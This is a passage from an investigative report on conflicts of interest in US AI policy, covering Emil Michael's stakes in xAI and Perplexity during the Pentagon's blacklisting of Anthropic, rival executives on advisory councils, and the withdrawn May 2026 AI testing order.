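Musk's companies also do conventional lobbying. X spent $720,000 on federal lobbying in 2025, partly on AI issues, according to the Revolving Door Project. That is far less than the $250 million or more that Musk spent supporting Trump in the 2024 election. His election spending did not prevent a later quarrel with the president, but few other AI executives could have repaired the relationship so quickly.

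Since Musk left government, the Justice Department has sided with xAI in court several times. Besides the Colorado and Minnesota cases, it asked a federal court to dismiss a suit by the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. The suit accuses xAI of violating the Clean Air Act by running plants in Tennessee and Mississippi without the required permits and polluting the air excessively. The administration's support for building data centres might explain the department's position, but Trump's order against state AI laws can't, because the Clean Air Act is a federal law. There is no public record of Musk asking for help.

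A year before he called Trump about the AI testing order in May 2026, Musk was still a special government employee (SGE). He would probably have needed a waiver then to give the president the same advice about a rule aimed at so few developers.

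## A Pentagon official with shares in Anthropic's rivals

Emil Michael has worked full-time for the government since May 2025, so the looser rules for special government employees (SGEs) that covered Sacks and Musk do not apply to him. As under secretary for research and engineering, he is the Pentagon's chief technology officer and manages its dealings with AI companies. In early 2026 he led the department's dispute with Anthropic over how the military could use the company's Claude models. He owned shares at the time in Perplexity, an AI search company that competes with Anthropic, and had owned part of Musk's xAI until January.

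Michael had spent most of his career in technology, including four years as Uber's chief business officer, according to *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war* (Lazarus, 2026). When Trump nominated him, he held positions at about 30 companies, many of which had given him stock.

### What he owned and when he sold it

Michael set out his plans for these investments in an ethics agreement of 20 March 2025, published by the Office of Government Ethics (OGE). He promised to sell a long list of them within 90 days of his confirmation, including shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia and a stake in one of Craft Ventures' funds. Perplexity was not on the list. He agreed to resign from the company but could keep his stock, provided he stayed out of any particular matter that would directly and predictably affect it or obtained a waiver. The agreement does not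 name xAI. He held those shares through an entity called KQ Partners, according to International Business Times UK's *Who is Emil Michael?*

Michael's earlier role at Perplexity was advisory, although Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons* describes him as a board member. The difference matters because a separate rule for Pentagon staff bars former directors for two years from taking part in contracts and other specific cases involving their old company, unless the department authorises it. The rule as Michael described it does not mention advisers.

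Some of his Perplexity stock had not yet vested when he signed the agreement. After he resigned, Perplexity could buy that part back for no more than he had paid, or let him keep it, so the company had some control over how much of its stock a senior Pentagon official owned.

| Date | Michael's investments | The Pentagon and AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Discloses $500,000 to $1 million in xAI and $2 million to $10 million in Perplexity | Michael takes office in May |
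| July 2025 | Owns both stakes | The Pentagon picks xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools and gives Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| 4 December 2025 | Owns both stakes | Michael and Anthropic's Dario Amodei begin exchanging emails about limits on Claude |
| 18 December 2025 | Receives a certificate of divestiture for xAI | Talks with Anthropic continue |
| 22 December 2025 | Owns both stakes | The Pentagon agrees to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform |
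| 9 January 2026 | Sells xAI for $5 million to $25 million | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders that AI contracts allow "any lawful use" |
| 27 February 2026 | Owns the Perplexity stake | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announces a Pentagon deal |
| 2–3 March 2026 | Owns the Perplexity stake | Michael writes the case against Anthropic, and Hegseth formally designates it a supply-chain risk |
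| June 2026 | Sells Perplexity for $5 million to $25 million | Anthropic is challenging the designation in two courts |

Officials report values in ranges, so outsiders can't calculate his exact profit. If his xAI shares were worth $1 million when he disclosed them and he sold them for $5 million, he gained $4 million. If they rose from $500,000 to $25 million, he gained $24.5 million. The $24 million windfall reported in headlines is therefore close to the maximum.

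The range for Perplexity is even less informative, running from a $5 million loss to a $23 million gain. If the company bought back some of the unvested stock, he had fewer shares to sell than he had disclosed. It is not publicly known who bought the xAI shares.

As a full-time official, Michael could get the tax deferral that Sacks could not, so tax was a weak reason to keep his xAI shares until January. A better reason is that shares in private companies can be hard to sell. The Office of Government Ethics lists five certificates of divestiture for him, all numbered 2025, so he apparently did not get another for the Perplexity sale.

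### Two limits on Claude

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding it to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which draws on the emails between Michael and Amodei.

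Amodei told Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. If he was right, a promise to obey the law would give Americans little protection. Anthropic also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the two limits.

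The Pentagon held that the law and the elected president decide what the military may do, and that a supplier should not have a veto. Michael told reporters that a company couldn't sell AI to the department and then stop it from doing the department's work. Ma (2026) reports that he had also been alarmed to learn how much the military relied on Anthropic. By Michael's account, Anthropic said at a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander would have good reason to dislike that arrangement. Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a vendor with control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty during operations.

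These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from somebody else, but it went much further. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Amodei didn't, Hegseth said, he would either designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

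Michael gave the written justification in a four-page memo dated 2 March. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the company had become hostile in the press. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, which press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

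### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court, as Lawfare explains. The courts reached opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that the administration appealed the order. On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law at issue concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new model before deployment. She concluded that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it.

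The case in Washington, D.C. concerns a broader law from 2018. In April the appeals court there refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the military's need for AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

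Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority read the 2018 law to cover anyone who might "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as the government wants, even with good intentions. Anthropic had argued that it has no remote off switch. The judges replied that it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage, whereas Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or be called a security threat.

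That designation remains in force, although Lin set aside the one made under the other law. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

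Anthropic's claims were about free speech, fair procedure and the limits of the two laws, so neither ruling settles whether Michael should have been involved. But his private interest matters more because the appeals court took the Pentagon's reasons largely from his memo.

### Whether section 208 applied

The simplest case under section 208 would be the agreement of 22 December. xAI was a party to it, and Michael still owned xAI shares worth at least $500,000, and probably far more by then. Shares in a private company have no exempt amount. If he took a significant part in that agreement without a waiver, he very likely broke the law. The certificate he had received four days earlier would not have changed this, because it only defers tax.

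Richard Painter, a former White House ethics counsel, said no decent ethics lawyer would let a defence official keep AI stock while working on AI. "You would have a very high chance of violating the criminal statute," he told reporters. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations" and that any claims otherwise were false. The Pentagon did not answer detailed questions, according to International Business Times UK, so the public does not know whether Michael stayed out of the xAI agreements or had a waiver. OGE's list of certificates includes a few waivers for other officials but labels none of Michael's entries as waivers. This is only weak evidence that he had none, because agencies can grant waivers without publishing them.

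Painter's warning also applies to the talks with Anthropic. From 4 December to 9 January, Michael was negotiating the terms on which Claude could join GenAI.mil while he owned part of xAI, which was joining the same platform. Harsh terms for Anthropic might have sent users to xAI's Grok, but they might equally have sent users to another supplier, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove a direct effect on xAI.

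When Michael wrote his memo in March, he had sold his xAI stock but still owned stock in Perplexity. Most elements of section 208 were present. He wrote the memo himself, it concerned one named company, and he knew he owned shares in a competitor. It remains doubtful whether blacklisting Anthropic would directly and predictably help Perplexity. Goldstein argues in *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* that it could, by damaging Anthropic's commercial business and its chances of winning government contracts.

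Perplexity had no direct contract with the Pentagon, so removing Claude from military systems would not obviously bring it work. But it had an agreement to offer its search engine to all civilian agencies, and Trump's order took Claude away from all of them. Perplexity could plausibly have benefited, though an agency that lost Claude might have chosen ChatGPT or Gemini instead. Even if section 208 did not apply, OGE's impartiality rule may have. The Pentagon could have avoided the question by having him sell his Perplexity shares in 2025 along with those in Alphabet and Microsoft.

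### Who else wanted Anthropic out

Michael had far more access than any lobbyist, since he ran the negotiations and then wrote the government's case. But he did not make the decision alone. Trump and Hegseth had announced their measures before he finished the memo. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms in every AI contract, not just Anthropic's. The Pentagon's chief information officer and its under secretary for acquisition jointly recommended the designation. Their recommendation was not fully independent of Michael, because they attached his memo to it and he had been handling the talks for three months.

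Michael's emails also count against a financial motive. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin cited this as a reason to doubt that the Pentagon feared sabotage. The email is also hard to reconcile with a plan to drive out Anthropic for Perplexity's benefit, because a deal would have kept Claude in use.

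The most visible winner was OpenAI, which announced its Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. No one has reported that Michael owns OpenAI shares. He did advise Tools for Humanity, a company that scans people's eyes to verify that they are human and is also run by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Michael kept some of that company's cryptocurrency tokens when he took office. The tokens are a much weaker interest than shares in a competitor, because a military contract for OpenAI would have no obvious effect on their price.

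OpenAI has since expanded its defence work and hired Dan Driscoll, the former Army secretary, two months after he resigned, according to *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026). There is no evidence that the prospect of such a job influenced any decision about Anthropic.

The improper motive Lin found was political. She concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the administration. Trump's and Hegseth's posts support her conclusion, since both attacked the company's politics at length. An under secretary with no investments would have worked for the same two men and would probably have written a similar memo.

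The December agreement with xAI is harder to judge. The Pentagon already worked with the company and wanted several AI suppliers, so it had ordinary reasons to sign. But it has not said who negotiated the terms, and Michael, whose job covered such agreements, sold his shares 18 days after the agreement.

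## Rival executives on official councils

Sacks, Musk and Michael each held a government role that none of their competitors shared. An official council can seat competitors together, so that each hears what the others tell the government. The United States has put rival technology executives on such councils several times, but has usually left out some of the main AI developers.

### The president's science council

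Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025 but named no outside members until March 2026. The first 13 came from almost every part of the AI business:

| Main link to AI | Members |
|---|---|
| Developing models | Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Sergey Brin (Google) |
| Selling chips | Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD) |
| Selling servers or data-centre capacity | Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (Oracle), Michael Dell (Dell Technologies) |
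| Investing in start-ups | Marc Andreessen (Andreessen Horowitz), Fred Ehrsam (Paradigm, Coinbase), David Friedberg (The Production Board) |
| Developing nuclear power, which data centres could use | Jacob DeWitte (Oklo), Bob Mumgaard (Commonwealth Fusion Systems) |
| University research | John Martinis (University of California, Santa Barbara) |

Oracle therefore had two seats, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI had none. Including its two co-chairs, the council had 15 of a possible 24 members, and the White House said it would appoint more.

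Competitors had served on the council before. PCAST's minutes of a November 2024 meeting, *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), list Su alongside Nvidia chief scientist William Dally, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Phil Venables of Google. But they sat among many academics. In Trump's first term, according to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026), eight of the 15 members were university scientists. Only two of the seven from industry were chief executives, and the other five ran research or technology at their companies.

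The Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) says the new members lack technical expertise. That is unfair to several of them, since Martinis has a Nobel Prize in physics, and Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering. A better criticism is that chief executives are paid to advance the whole company, which makes it harder for them than for research directors to answer a technical question without defending a business plan.

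The co-chairs are David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and they have two powers that the other members and ordinary lobbyists lack. Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), requires agencies to give the council scientific and technical information when the co-chairs ask for it, as far as the law permits. The co-chairs can also request security clearances for members so that the council can advise on classified matters.

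The order reserves the two chairs for the science adviser and the special adviser for AI and crypto. The day after the White House announced the members, Sacks said he was leaving the AI and crypto post, yet he stayed on as co-chair. Unless Trump changed the order or let him keep the adviser's title, his staying on doesn't fit the order's terms. His 2025 waivers were for the adviser's job, and it is unclear whether he has new ones for the council.

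### What the public can find out

Trump's order doesn't specify whether the outside members are special government employees (SGEs) or representatives of their industries. Its term for them, "distinguished individuals and representatives", could mean either. They are unpaid but can claim travel expenses under the rules for people who serve the government intermittently. That provision and the usual practice of appointing experts for their own judgement both suggest that they are SGEs.

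If so, section 208 applies to them. The advisory committee exemption would let Huang discuss a rule for all chipmakers despite his job at Nvidia, but it would not cover his shares. The Revolving Door Project put his fortune at $187.1 billion in May 2026, and most of it is Nvidia stock, so he would need a waiver. Zuckerberg and Brin would have the same problem with a rule for model developers.

No financial disclosure or waiver for any of the 13 members appears to be public. The missing disclosures are unsurprising for unpaid special government employees, but anyone can request a copy of a waiver. If the members need no waivers because they are representatives, the White House should say whom they represent, since Meta's Mark Zuckerberg could not plausibly speak for a rival such as OpenAI.

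How open the new council will be is also uncertain. The order applies the Federal Advisory Committee Act only "insofar as" it "may apply", but the council is the kind of group that the act covers. The previous council followed the act. For example, the Department of Energy's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2024) gave public notice of a two-hour meeting that anyone could watch online. The new council can also do much of its work in private by creating subcommittees.

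The order gives the energy secretary most of the president's duties under the act, and the Energy Department funds and staffs the council. When Trump named the members, the secretary was Chris Wright, a former board member of DeWitte's company, Oklo. The Revolving Door Project notes that the department had also chosen Dell and Nvidia to build a supercomputer in 2025. The department therefore buys from some members' companies while being responsible for keeping the council open to scrutiny, although it does not decide on the members' waivers.

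In a February 2026 letter, Foushee (2026) and other members of Congress complained to Sacks and Kratsios that there were no recent public records of the council's progress or membership. The administration's review of its science and technology work in 2025 had not mentioned the council. The lawmakers asked for a formal report on the council's plans. The White House named the members five weeks later, though possibly not because of the letter.

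The council does not appear to have published any minutes or recommendations as of early December 2026, and it is unclear whether it has met in public. It had no outside members when Trump issued the AI Action Plan and the order against state AI laws, so it can't have shaped either. Some of its future members did try to influence these policies. In December 2025, a week before Trump signed the order, Huang urged lawmakers not to let states regulate AI.

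A council seat probably adds little to Huang's access. He told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited him to call whenever he needed the president or the administration, and that "they're always available". A seat may add more to the access of a less famous member such as Mumgaard.

The council's first known assignment on AI came on 15 October, when a White House AI task force asked it for a report on risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The task force has 120 days to finish its own work, so the council has until about mid-February 2027 at the latest.

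The third area is the most delicate for a council with two model developers on it. Members could join a general discussion of how society should control AI, regardless of their financial interests, but if the discussion turns to specific duties for frontier developers, Zuckerberg and Brin should leave or have waivers. The public may see the final report without learning whether they left or had waivers.

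### The Homeland Security board

The Biden administration's closest equivalent had almost the opposite gaps in its membership. In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board to advise on the use of AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. They included Altman, Amodei, Huang, Su, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai. Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, so neither Zuckerberg nor Musk had a seat.

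That exclusion left nobody on the board with Meta's reasons to object to a recommendation. Meta was then the leading American developer of downloadable models, while most of the AI developers on the board sold access to models they kept on their own servers. A recommendation that suited those companies might have been unworkable for Meta.

But the board had more members from outside the industry than the 2026 council. They included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the heads of several civil rights groups, the governor of Maryland and the mayor of Seattle. Airline, oil and defence executives also had seats. Their companies buy AI, so they have reason to resist developers who want customers to take the blame when a product fails.

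The board's main work centered on the question of blame. In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. Its recommendations for developers included testing their models for dangerous capabilities.

Voluntary duties suited every company on the board, including the customers. But the framework would probably have been voluntary even if academics had written all of it, because the department had little legal power to impose duties on AI developers. The civil rights leaders on the board could argue for stricter wording but could not give the department new powers.

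The board's legal basis also allowed less openness than PCAST's. Biden's AI order created the board under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt a committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Such an exemption does not lift the conflict-of-interest restrictions in section 208.

The board lasted less than nine months. In January 2025 the department's new leadership ended all memberships of its advisory committees, and Trump revoked the order under which the board was set up. Because the dismissals covered every committee, they are not evidence that an AI company wanted this board closed.

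### Schmidt's commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence is older and left a fuller record. Congress created it in 2018 to recommend how the United States should use AI for defence and keep its lead over China. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired it while he still owned a large stake in Google's parent company, Alphabet. The other 14 commissioners included Catz of Oracle, Andy Jassy of Amazon's cloud business, Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google's cloud business.

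Oracle, Amazon and Microsoft were fighting over a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. According to the Revolving Door Project, Catz was accused of using a private dinner with Trump to argue against giving Amazon the contract. The Pentagon chose Microsoft in 2019 and cancelled the contract in 2021. Catz's alleged remarks may not have mattered, since Trump had a long-running quarrel with Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

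The dinner took place in April 2018, before the commission existed. If the accusation is true, Catz made her case against a competitor where it could not answer. On the commission, which included Jassy, the members worked on what they could agree about. A single example can't establish that executives generally lobby against rivals in private and cooperate with them on official councils, but it would be sensible for them to do so.

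The commissioners agreed in their 2021 final report that federal spending on AI research should double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Some of that money would have paid for computing from the commissioners' own companies, and none of them had a commercial reason to argue for less. Universities would have gained too, and Foushee and her colleagues, who had no seat on the commission, still cite the target with approval. By their figures, federal AI spending has reached only about a tenth of the target, so agreement among well-connected executives was not enough to get Congress to fund it.

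CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. It found no indication that he had broken any ethics rules. A recommendation to spend more on AI could help an investor without naming any of his companies, as could the crypto rules that Sacks worked on.

The commission at first met in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied, so the commission had to open its meetings and records. The ruling is relevant to PCAST because it shows that outsiders can sometimes enforce openness even if they can't challenge who has a seat.

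### Executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army gave four technology executives a more unusual position. It commissioned them as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, in a new unit called Detachment 201, to advise on technology:

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer and by then an adviser to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by other former OpenAI staff

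The Army expected about 120 hours of service a year from each of them, and they kept their civilian jobs.

Federal law classes a reserve officer as an SGE while he is on active duty solely for training or has been called up involuntarily. If he volunteers for more than 130 days of extended active duty, the law treats him as a regular officer under most of the conflict-of-interest statutes. The four would stay under that limit even if they served each of their 120 hours on a different day. These rules don't address shorter voluntary duty for other purposes, but the general definition of an SGE would probably cover it.

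As SGEs they can keep their salaries, but section 208 still bars them from taking part in particular matters that affect their employers or their shares. They can't use the exemption for outside jobs or the easier kind of waiver, which PCAST's members could use as SGEs, because both are for advisory committees and a military unit is not one. Sankar would need the stricter waiver, under section 208(b)(1), before he could advise on a Palantir contract.

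According to The Wall Street Journal, the Army said it would keep the men away from projects that could benefit them or their companies financially. The rule is sensible for contracts but hard to apply to general advice. If all four tell the Army to buy more commercial software and build less of its own, the advice may be excellent, but it would also benefit Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, and it would probably count as broad policy under section 208.

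Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Weil's commission is a poor explanation for the contract, because officials must have negotiated it before he took the oath. Anthropic, Google and xAI received similar agreements a month later, though none had an officer in the detachment. The unit may still help its members' companies learn what the Army finds difficult and might buy next. Even without revealing any secrets, an officer can return to work with a better idea of which products to develop.

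### What rivals correct and what they share

*Conflict of Interest Requirements for Federal Advisory Committees* (Berg, 1989) already discussed the hope that a committee can "discount or offset" a member's bias. The other members can discount her advice only if they know what she owns, so confidential disclosure makes this harder. To offset her bias, the council needs somebody with the opposite interest and enough knowledge to argue back.

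Huang and Su are such a pair on PCAST. If Huang recommended that federal laboratories adopt a technical standard that only Nvidia's chips could meet, Su would notice before anyone in the White House did. But neither has a commercial reason to ask whether the laboratories need so many chips. Nor do others on the council, since Dell sells servers that contain the chips, Oracle rents them out, and DeWitte hopes to supply the electricity. When the question is how much to invest in AI, the council's companies are more like parts of a supply chain than rivals.

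The FDA evidence concerns individual experts with ties to several companies, so it doesn't settle how far the biases of rival executives would offset each other. On a council of founders, each member has a strong interest in one company. The members could produce balanced advice, or they could trade favours by not opposing each other's interests.

More academics would help, but only if they know the subject and don't depend on the same companies for money. Martinis is an expert on quantum computing, not on the safety of frontier models, and he co-founded a quantum computing company. A safety researcher, a large customer and a trade union could each challenge something the current members agree on.

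The companies without a seat still have business ties to council members or their firms. Andreessen's firm has a stake in OpenAI, and Oracle builds data centres for it. Google and Nvidia have both invested in Anthropic. Ellison put $1 billion into Musk's takeover of Twitter, which is now part of the same business as xAI. But an investor or supplier is an unreliable advocate. For example, the council might consider requiring developers to keep their strongest models in specially secured data centres. Anthropic would have to pay for the security, while Google, despite owning part of Anthropic, could profit by selling it.

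The absent companies can reach the government in other ways. On 3 December the AI task force met SpaceX, which now owns xAI, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Three of the six companies have nobody on PCAST. The meeting was about carrying out an accord that the companies had signed, so it did not make up for having no part in the council's report on risk.

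Whoever drafts that report will choose which dangers to include and which remedies to compare. If Meta and Google help write the chapter on controlling models, OpenAI and Anthropic may not see it until the task force already has a preferred option. The two companies could still object, and the task force could listen, but they would be arguing against the president's official science advisers, who might have seen classified evidence that the companies had not.

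## The AI testing order called off in May 2026

The executive order that Trump declined to sign on 21 May 2026 is the most direct test of whether an adviser's access changed a safety measure. A late draft leaked, and the version he signed twelve days later is public, so anyone can compare the two.

### What the draft would have done

The order was a response to the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos model. In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about the model, as Binkley and O'Brien reported in *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

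At the end of April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, began working on the order with the large AI companies. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic commented on the wording and told officials what they could not accept. The office's lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements, and the draft skipped the usual review by other agencies, according to a source cited in TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting. So at least three competing companies commented on the draft before most of the government did.

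Some officials wanted a tougher system. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested in May that the government might license AI models much as the FDA approves drugs. Kahn reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media.

The draft was much milder. Most of it concerned the government's own computers, a clearinghouse for software flaws and the hiring of cybersecurity staff. Only section 3 dealt with frontier models. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces the full text, under which the review would have worked like this:

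1. Within 60 days, agencies would develop a classified test of models' hacking skills and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models crossed it and so counted as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer could choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 90 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government would choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

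The 90-day period ended when the partners got the model, as The Washington Times (2026) noted, although many news reports described it as 90 days before public release. A company that wanted banks to have a model on 1 October and the public to have it on 1 November could have given the government access as early as 3 July, almost four months before the public release.

The draft gave the government no power to block a model, and one clause stated that nothing in section 3 authorised mandatory licensing. Sources quoted by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP* said the draft also did not specify what officials would do if their tests found a model dangerous.

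### From Tuesday night to Friday

Companies began receiving details of the order from the White House on the night of Tuesday 19 May, according to E&E News' *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday*. According to the Washington Post's *Silicon override* (2026), three officials had briefed David Sacks on the order earlier that week, and he told them he could live with it but wanted a shorter review period. The officials included Michael Kratsios, Sacks's co-chair on the president's science council.

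On Wednesday the White House invited the heads of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. Officials were still arguing late that night about how much the order would burden the industry. Cai, Haslett and Wendler reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* (2026) that Sacks, whom officials had counted as a supporter, began raising objections.

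On Thursday morning Sacks called Trump. A senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks did so "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it". The White House canceled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that he feared the order "could have been a blocker".

Accounts differ on when Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg spoke to the president. Axios reports that both conversations took place between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, early enough to influence the decision. The Post reports that calls from both men and others helped persuade Trump to postpone the signing. But a source in the same report says Musk and Zuckerberg called on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone, and that Trump then told his staff the order could not move forward.

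Musk called the Post's story false. He wrote on X that he still did not know what was in the order and that Trump had spoken to him only "after declining to sign". According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Meta also said that Zuckerberg had talked to Trump only after the cancellation.

Both men had reason to play down their part, but their denials fit the Post's sequence of events. Musk's claim that he did not know the contents is also plausible, because xAI is not among the five companies that Frazier and Rozenshtein list as invited. If the calls came on Thursday afternoon, they cannot have caused the postponement, though they may have discouraged Trump from signing the order soon afterwards.

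Officials at the National Economic Council and on the vice president's staff may also have influenced the decision. People familiar with the matter told Semafor that Musk and others had won them over. If Musk knew nothing about the order, that account is also wrong about him. The evidence about Sacks is stronger, because Politico and the Post each had several sources for his intervention. Sacks did not respond to Politico's request for comment.

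### What Sacks argued

Sacks told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, and that federal reviews would slow them down and help China catch up. He also said the order could delay small updates to existing models. Officials who had worked on the draft replied that it would not delay minor updates and that 90 days was a maximum.

He also warned that a future administration could abuse the system. Officials answered that the order would not bind a future president. That is true, but a president who wanted compulsory testing would still inherit a finished benchmark, trained staff and companies used to handing over their models.

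Sacks's best argument was that a voluntary review could become compulsory in practice. One White House official said all the companies had promised to take part. A developer that later refused would stand out, and it might also hope to sell its models to the government. Even with a clause against licensing, a company could still worry about what officials would do if it refused.

### What each company stood to gain or lose

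OpenAI and Anthropic supported the voluntary review, Zuckerberg and Musk reportedly opposed it, and Google and Microsoft did not take a clear side in public. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government".

Most of these companies had already accepted some government testing. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). So Musk's company, xAI, had agreed to pre-release tests about two weeks before he reportedly lobbied against them. The announcement did not mention Meta.

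The order would have delayed the companies with the most capable models, which in May were Anthropic, with Mythos, and OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 was almost as capable. Meta and xAI might have used the delay to catch up. If companies cared only about slowing their competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI should have opposed the order, and Meta and xAI should have supported it.

Anthropic had a reason to want a common procedure. The White House had stopped it from giving Mythos to more companies, but had not scrutinized OpenAI the same way when it widened access to GPT-5.5. Under the order, the NSA would have applied the same threshold to both models. OpenAI might have lost its advantage over Anthropic, so its support for the order is harder to explain as an attempt to hurt a rival. It may have valued predictable rules, or the reputation for safety it gained from backing them.

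Three people told Politico that industry officials had asked the White House to cut the 90 days to 14. The officials' companies have not been named, so OpenAI or Anthropic could have been privately trying to weaken the order's main provision while publicly praising the order.

Meta and xAI may have expected their own models to cross the threshold soon. A 90-day wait would do the most harm to a company that is catching up and has just built a competitive model. The draft also made no exception for downloadable models, which Meta has released. These are possible motives, and both men may simply have thought the order was bad policy.

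Sacks's own stake is less clear, assuming he had finished selling his xAI shares. The software companies in Craft's portfolio could benefit from getting new models sooner, but could also suffer if hackers got those models first.

A conflict of interest could also have favoured stricter rules. Emil Michael, who still owned his Perplexity shares, was among the officials who wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, reportedly out of fear that China would misuse them.

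### The draft and the signed order

Wiles led a group of officials, including Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who tried to revive the order, according to *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*. They had support among Trump's voters. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to test AI models before release. Trump discussed the order with Sacks and White House staff on Monday 1 June and signed it in private the next day.

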